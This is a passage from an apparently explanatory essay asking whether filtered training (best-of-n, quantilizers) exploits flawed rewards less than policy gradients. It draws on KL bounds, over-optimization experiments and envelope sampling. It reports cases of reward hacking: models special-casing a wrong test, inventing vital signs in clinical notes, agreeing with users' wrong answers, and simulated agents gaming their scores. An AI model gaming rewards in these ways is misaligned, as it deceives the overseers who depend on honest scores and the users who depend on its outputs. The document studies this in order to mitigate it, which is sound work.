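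Measured divergences are hard to compare because per-token and per-response figures can differ a thousandfold. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* reports KL divergences of 0.022 and 0.041 for two versions of its teacher. If these are nats per token, the change over a 1,000-token response is 22 or 41 nats, far more than three ideal rounds of best-of-16 would produce. If they are nats per response, both are smaller than the change from ideal filtering on a prompt with a 95% success rate. Both figures come from repeated training on stored samples, so they do not directly measure an ordinary GRPO run.

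Success rates give at least a lower limit on the divergence. If training raises the average success rate from $p$ to $q$, the average KL divergence per response must be at least

$$q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

In Chaudhry's experiment, filtering raised the accuracy of randomly sampled answers from 42.5% to 51–54%, which requires a divergence of only 0.02 to 0.04 bits at minimum. GRPO raised it to 70–77%, which requires at least 0.22 to 0.36 bits. Ideal filtering on the same problems would have raised it to 100%, with a divergence of at least 1.2 bits. The actual divergences for filtering and GRPO were probably well above their minimums, because any change in style or length, such as GRPO's longer answers, adds to the divergence.

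## Whether filtered training exploits flawed rewards less

One round of ideal filtering limits how much more likely any response can become, including responses that exploit a flaw in the reward, while policy gradient training has no such limit. But the limit loosens with every round of filtering, and in the main experiment comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning at equal reward, best-of-n had no consistent advantage.

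### The argument that filtering is safer

Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task well. Some writers on AI safety forums expect reward-conditioned imitation to produce less of it than policy gradients do. One of them compares policy gradients to searching for the image that a classifier rates most strongly as "cat", which produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. The same writer compares conditioned imitation to asking a generative model for an image captioned "cat", which produces an ordinary cat because the model imitates its training images.

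The argument has three premises:

- Filtering keeps the model close to the original one.
- It only selects among behaviours that the model already shows.
- A model that changes less finds fewer flaws in the reward.

The third premise is plausible because learned reward models make more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. *Reward Model Hacking as a Challenge for Reward Learning* warns that an agent might exploit those mistakes even if the human judgements used to train the reward model were perfect.

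The same forum writer expects new exploits to spread slowly. Suppose an agent imitates the top 5% of its last 10,000 attempts, and one attempt used a new exploit that earned a very high reward. That attempt is only one of the 500 examples the agent imitates, so people should have time to notice the exploit. A critic replied that a network could learn from that single example that much higher rewards are possible and immediately start aiming for them. This objection is stronger when the agent receives a numerical target than when it receives only the label "top 5%", because with numerical targets the network has to generalise to unfamiliar values.

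Another forum argument, which applies only to reward tokens, is that a model trained to imitate attempts at every reward level might not develop a preference for high reward itself. A filtered model is trained only on successes, so it doesn't share this possible advantage. Critics point out that a model faithfully imitating an agent with harmful aims could do as much damage as the agent itself.

### Quantilizers

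Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formalised the argument mathematically. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her proposal for a quantilizer, an agent that ranks the actions in a trusted base distribution by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ (the top 10% if $q=0.1$). The base distribution might describe what a person would do.

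No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. If $c(a)\ge 0$ is the hidden cost of action $a$, the average cost therefore satisfies

$$\sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,c(a)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base distribution and $\pi_q$ is the quantilizer. A 0.1-quantilizer costs at most 10 times as much as the base distribution on average, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. The bound holds whatever flaws the reward has. Taylor also proves that no other strategy does better while keeping costs this low.

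Top-percent imitation is a quantilizer learned from data, so it limits how much more likely any response can become. The success-conditioning formula implies a similar limit for other filters, since it multiplies an action's probability by $Q/V$ and $Q$ cannot exceed 1. If a share $p$ of the responses to a prompt passes, ideal filtering makes each response at most $1/p$ times as likely. The limit for best-of-n is $n$, so if one response in 10,000 does serious damage, best-of-16 can raise that to at most 16 in 10,000.

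A pass-or-fail filter gives the least protection on the hardest prompts. Suppose a model cannot solve a coding problem, but one response in 1,000 passes by exploiting a bug in the tests. After ideal filtering, the model would use the exploit every time, because no other responses pass. After one round of best-of-16, it would use the exploit in at most 1.6% of responses.

### Limits of the guarantee

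Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, allows the hidden part of the reward to be positive as well as negative. If the base distribution has an average hidden reward of at least $-k$, and no action has a hidden reward above $c$, the quantilizer's average hidden reward is at least

$$-\frac{k+(1-q)\,c}{q}$$

Without an upper limit $c$, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose half of a model's answers about a medicine include a safety warning, and the hidden reward is $M$ for answers with the warning and $-M$ for answers without it. The model's average hidden reward is zero however large $M$ is. If the grader prefers short answers and the filter keeps only the half without warnings, the average falls to $-M$. The base model looked safe because its good answers offset its bad ones, and the filter removed the good ones. Carey proves that when hidden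 rewards have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers, trained to imitate the highest-scoring human attempts, on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one task, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward without falling, but the reward measured how far it leaned forward. Reinforcement learning taught the robot to lean until it fell over. In another, a pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers to score indefinitely.

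The quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning on the real objective in all three tasks. But they did somewhat worse than imitating every human attempt in two tasks, including pinball, the only one where the guarantee applied. In the hopping task, imitating the top 1% of attempts did substantially better than imitating all of them, but milder selection made little difference. The human attempts were a safe starting point, and selecting among them with a flawed reward did not reliably improve the results.

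Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason to expect this is that selecting from the top 10% at each of five steps can make a particular sequence of actions 100,000 times as likely. Filtering complete attempts avoids this multiplication within a single round. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where a trusted base distribution would come from, and warns that stricter selection may seem to improve performance until it fails, possibly suddenly. A language model that already exploits its grader is a poor choice of base distribution.

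### Exploits over many rounds

The limits multiply when developers sample again from the filtered model, so three rounds of best-of-16 can make a response up to 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 times as likely. The table shows how an exploit that always gets the highest score would spread if it started as one response in 10,000, assuming that every round uses fresh samples and the model fits the filtered responses perfectly.

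| Rounds | Keeping the top 5% | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 4% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 80% | 34% |
| 4 | 100% | almost 100% |

The forum writer was therefore right that an exploit can stay rare at first, but the same selection later makes it common within a round or two. Developers have the best chance of catching it early if they inspect the responses that pass the filter. Suppose that after the first round of top-5% filtering, the model writes 10,000 responses, and about 20 contain the exploit. A reviewer who reads 100 of the responses at random has an 18% chance of seeing the exploit, but about a 99% chance if those 100 come from the 500 that pass the filter.

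The second premise, that filtering only selects existing behaviours, doesn't clearly separate the methods either, because a policy gradient also reinforces only responses the model has sampled. Policy gradient training does usually draw fresh samples many more times, which gives rare exploits more chances to appear and spread. But if an exploit is common enough to appear in the first batch, a filter selects it as it would any skill, as in the earlier example of made-up code output.

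A real network generalises from the responses it learns, so filtered training can also produce behaviours that the original model rarely or never showed, such as the invalid shortcuts in the string puzzles of Abdulsalam and colleagues.

### Over-optimization experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment on flawed rewards in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in large numbers, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller ones with either best-of-n or PPO. This let them see when raising the smaller model's score stopped improving responses by the gold standard.

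With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, an effect called over-optimization. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold scores by

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha'-\beta'\log d)$$

where the constants depend on the reward model's size and training data. On the first curve, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. They chose this curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then tested its predictions with samples as large as $n=60{,}000$.

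The gold score rose and then fell at much higher KL divergence under PPO than under best-of-n. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is unsuitable for comparing methods, so this difference doesn't show that best-of-n exploits flaws sooner. A model can move a long way in directions unrelated to the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can affect its behaviour considerably.

At equal scores from the small reward model, best-of-n and PPO looked much more alike. PPO initially had a lower gold score than best-of-n for the same small-model score but eventually reached a higher peak. Best-of-n was therefore safer under light optimization but had no clear advantage under heavy optimization. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier.

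These experiments used best-of-n only to choose responses at inference time, so the results apply only indirectly to filtered fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues list Decision Transformer among the methods that remained to be tested.

Later theory also suggests that best-of-n and reinforcement learning are similar in their ideal forms. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that the best-of-n policy approaches the best one available to reinforcement learning with a limit on KL divergence. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a version of best-of-n that randomly varies the number of samples. This version's KL divergence from the original model is at most 0.007 nats greater than that of the policy with the best trade-off between reward and divergence. Policies this similar would exploit nearly the same flaws in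 the reward.

The methods differ more in real training, where PPO has a larger KL divergence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes over-optimization as unavoidable when the reward is a learned model. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) found large differences in response length that estimated KL divergence did not reflect. The paper argues that best-of-n has an advantage here, because a method that explicitly optimizes against an estimate of the divergence may exploit its errors.

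### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The harm from strong selection depends on how large the reward's rare errors are. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. Gao and colleagues show that a response scoring two points above average then has an expected true quality one point above average. Half of the score advantage is error, but a higher score still means higher expected quality, so errors of this kind cannot explain why the gold score eventually fell.

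Heavy-tailed errors have a small but not negligible chance of being enormous. For example, a reward model might score 99% of responses accurately and give the other 1%, which are of average quality, an extremely high score. The table assumes that true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Selection | Chance that a wrongly scored response wins | Average quality |
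|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 4% | 1.0 |
| Best-of-16 | 15% | 1.5 |
| Best-of-64 | 47% | 1.2 |
| Best-of-256 | 92% | 0.2 |

Two ideal rounds of best-of-16 are equivalent to best-of-256, so the second round would undo most of the first round's improvement. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites a similar theoretical result, that best-of-n over-optimises at large $n$ when the reward model has a fixed amount of error.

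A limit on KL divergence gives little protection against heavy tails. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, cite work by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) on this problem. A short calculation shows how it arises. Let $P(t)$ be the original model's probability of writing a response with an error above $t$. If a new policy writes such a response with an additional probability of $\delta$, and otherwise behaves as before, then

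$$\mathrm{KL}\le\delta\log\frac{1}{P(t)}$$

while the average score rises by roughly $\delta t$ or more. Suppose $P(t)=1/t^2$ for large errors, and take $t$ to be one million and $\delta$ to be 0.1%. The KL divergence is at most 0.028 nats, but the average score rises by at least about 1,000. With normally distributed errors, responses this rare would have errors of only about seven standard deviations, and the same move would add less than a hundredth of a standard deviation. If the large errors hide large harms, the expected harm can grow just as the score does.

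One round of filtering handles this case better because keeping the top 1% makes no response more than 100 times as likely, whereas the other policy makes some responses about a billion times as likely. Filtering still changes the model more as measured by KL divergence, which is 4.6 nats, more than 160 times as much as in the example. The quantilizer's limit on individual probabilities is therefore a better argument for filtering than low KL divergence is.

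### Exploitation despite clean training data

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model exploited flawed tests more after filtered training, even though the filter could detect every exploit. GPT-4o-mini received programming problems along with their test cases, one of which was wrong. It could pass every test only by writing special code for the wrong one, and the researchers counted such code as a hack.

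1. Generate. The system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing. With this prompt, it hacked 28% of the time.
2. Filter. The researchers drew ten responses per problem, used a language model as judge to select honest ones, and removed any hacks that remained. They also checked the data by hand, removing two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
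3. Train. One model trained on the examples with the original system prompt, and another trained on the same examples without it.

The model trained without the prompt hacked significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind, while the model trained with the prompt hacked less often.

None of the examples contained a hack, so an ideal model would have learned never to hack. But the filter had checked only the final code, and the reasoning still showed the influence of the prompt. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, 32% included an intention to pass them, and 20% identified one as wrong. Training on these examples without the prompt taught the model to reason this way unprompted, which apparently increased hacking more than the honest code reduced it.

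The same examples raised the hacking rate of GPT-4o and lowered the rates of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. For every model, training without the prompt led to more hacking than training with it, so the effect does not depend entirely on hidden patterns that only copies of the same model can pick up. The researchers did not train on the code alone, which would have tested more directly whether the reasoning was responsible.

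This risk arises when developers sample with extra instructions or hints and then remove them for training. Ordinary filtering uses the same prompt for sampling and training, and hacking fell under that condition. The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why current leading models hack rewards. But their experiment shows that even a perfect check on outcomes may not be enough, because the kept examples can pass on a tendency that the check does not measure.

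### Finding rare exploits before training

Researchers have recently tried to repair the reward before optimising against it. Developers often correct an automated judge using expert labels on a few responses. If those responses come from the original model, the labels may miss the rare responses that training will make common.

Dandapanthula and colleagues propose envelope sampling, a different way to choose which responses the experts see. It starts from the policy that training against the uncorrected judge would produce, then gives extra weight to responses that are rare even under that policy. The simplest version draws responses from this policy and randomly discards some of the common ones. Experts therefore see more of the responses that the judge might wrongly favour. Developers then correct the judge and train the original model against the corrected judge, so envelope sampling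 does not filter the training data.

They tested this with a model that wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded completeness, which encouraged the model to invent vital signs such as blood pressure. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for expert physicians, and a second model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. The table shows the results after 128 updates of preference training, averaged over three runs.

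| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected with ordinary samples | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected with envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

In a second experiment, a model answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer, and a judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model originally chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Dandapanthula and colleagues calculated that optimising against the judge, with a penalty for moving away from the original model, would raise this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on ordinary samples left the error rate above 33%, while 256 labels on envelope samples reduced it to 2.1%.

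Filtering with the uncorrected judge would have had a similar problem. If the original model had a 3.1% chance of giving the wrong answer on each question, and the judge always preferred that answer, best-of-16 would choose it about 40% of the time. One round of selection can therefore make a rare behaviour common.

### The strongest reply for filtering

A defender of filtering can accept most of these results and still argue that filtering makes risk easier to control. With top-percent filtering or best-of-n, a developer can limit in advance how much more likely any response may become. To limit the increase to tenfold, the developer can keep the top 10% of responses in one round, or about the top 32% in each of two rounds. The developer can also inspect every training example before the model changes. Policy gradient training has no comparable limit, and it keeps producing new samples,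 so there is no fixed dataset to inspect.

The forum writer also suggests drawing a fixed share of each round's data, such as half, from the original human examples. If half the data comes from those examples and they contain no exploits, an ideally trained model would exploit the reward in at most half of its attempts. Developers can also train a new reward model on fresh labels before each round. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing reinforcement learning into $k$ such rounds raises the final gold score by $\beta' d\log k$. Fresh labels reduce the damage from unfamiliar responses, but in this calculation they don't remove the ordinary noise in the reward.

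The limit in this defence applies only to the ideal filtered policy, and a real model that memorises a harmful response can far exceed it. Limiting selection also limits improvement, and Chaudhry's single round of filtering barely changed the accuracy of the model's most likely answers. To show that filtering is safer for a given benefit, researchers would have to train models by filtering and by policy gradients against the same flawed reward, match them on true performance, and compare how often they exploit the reward's flaws.
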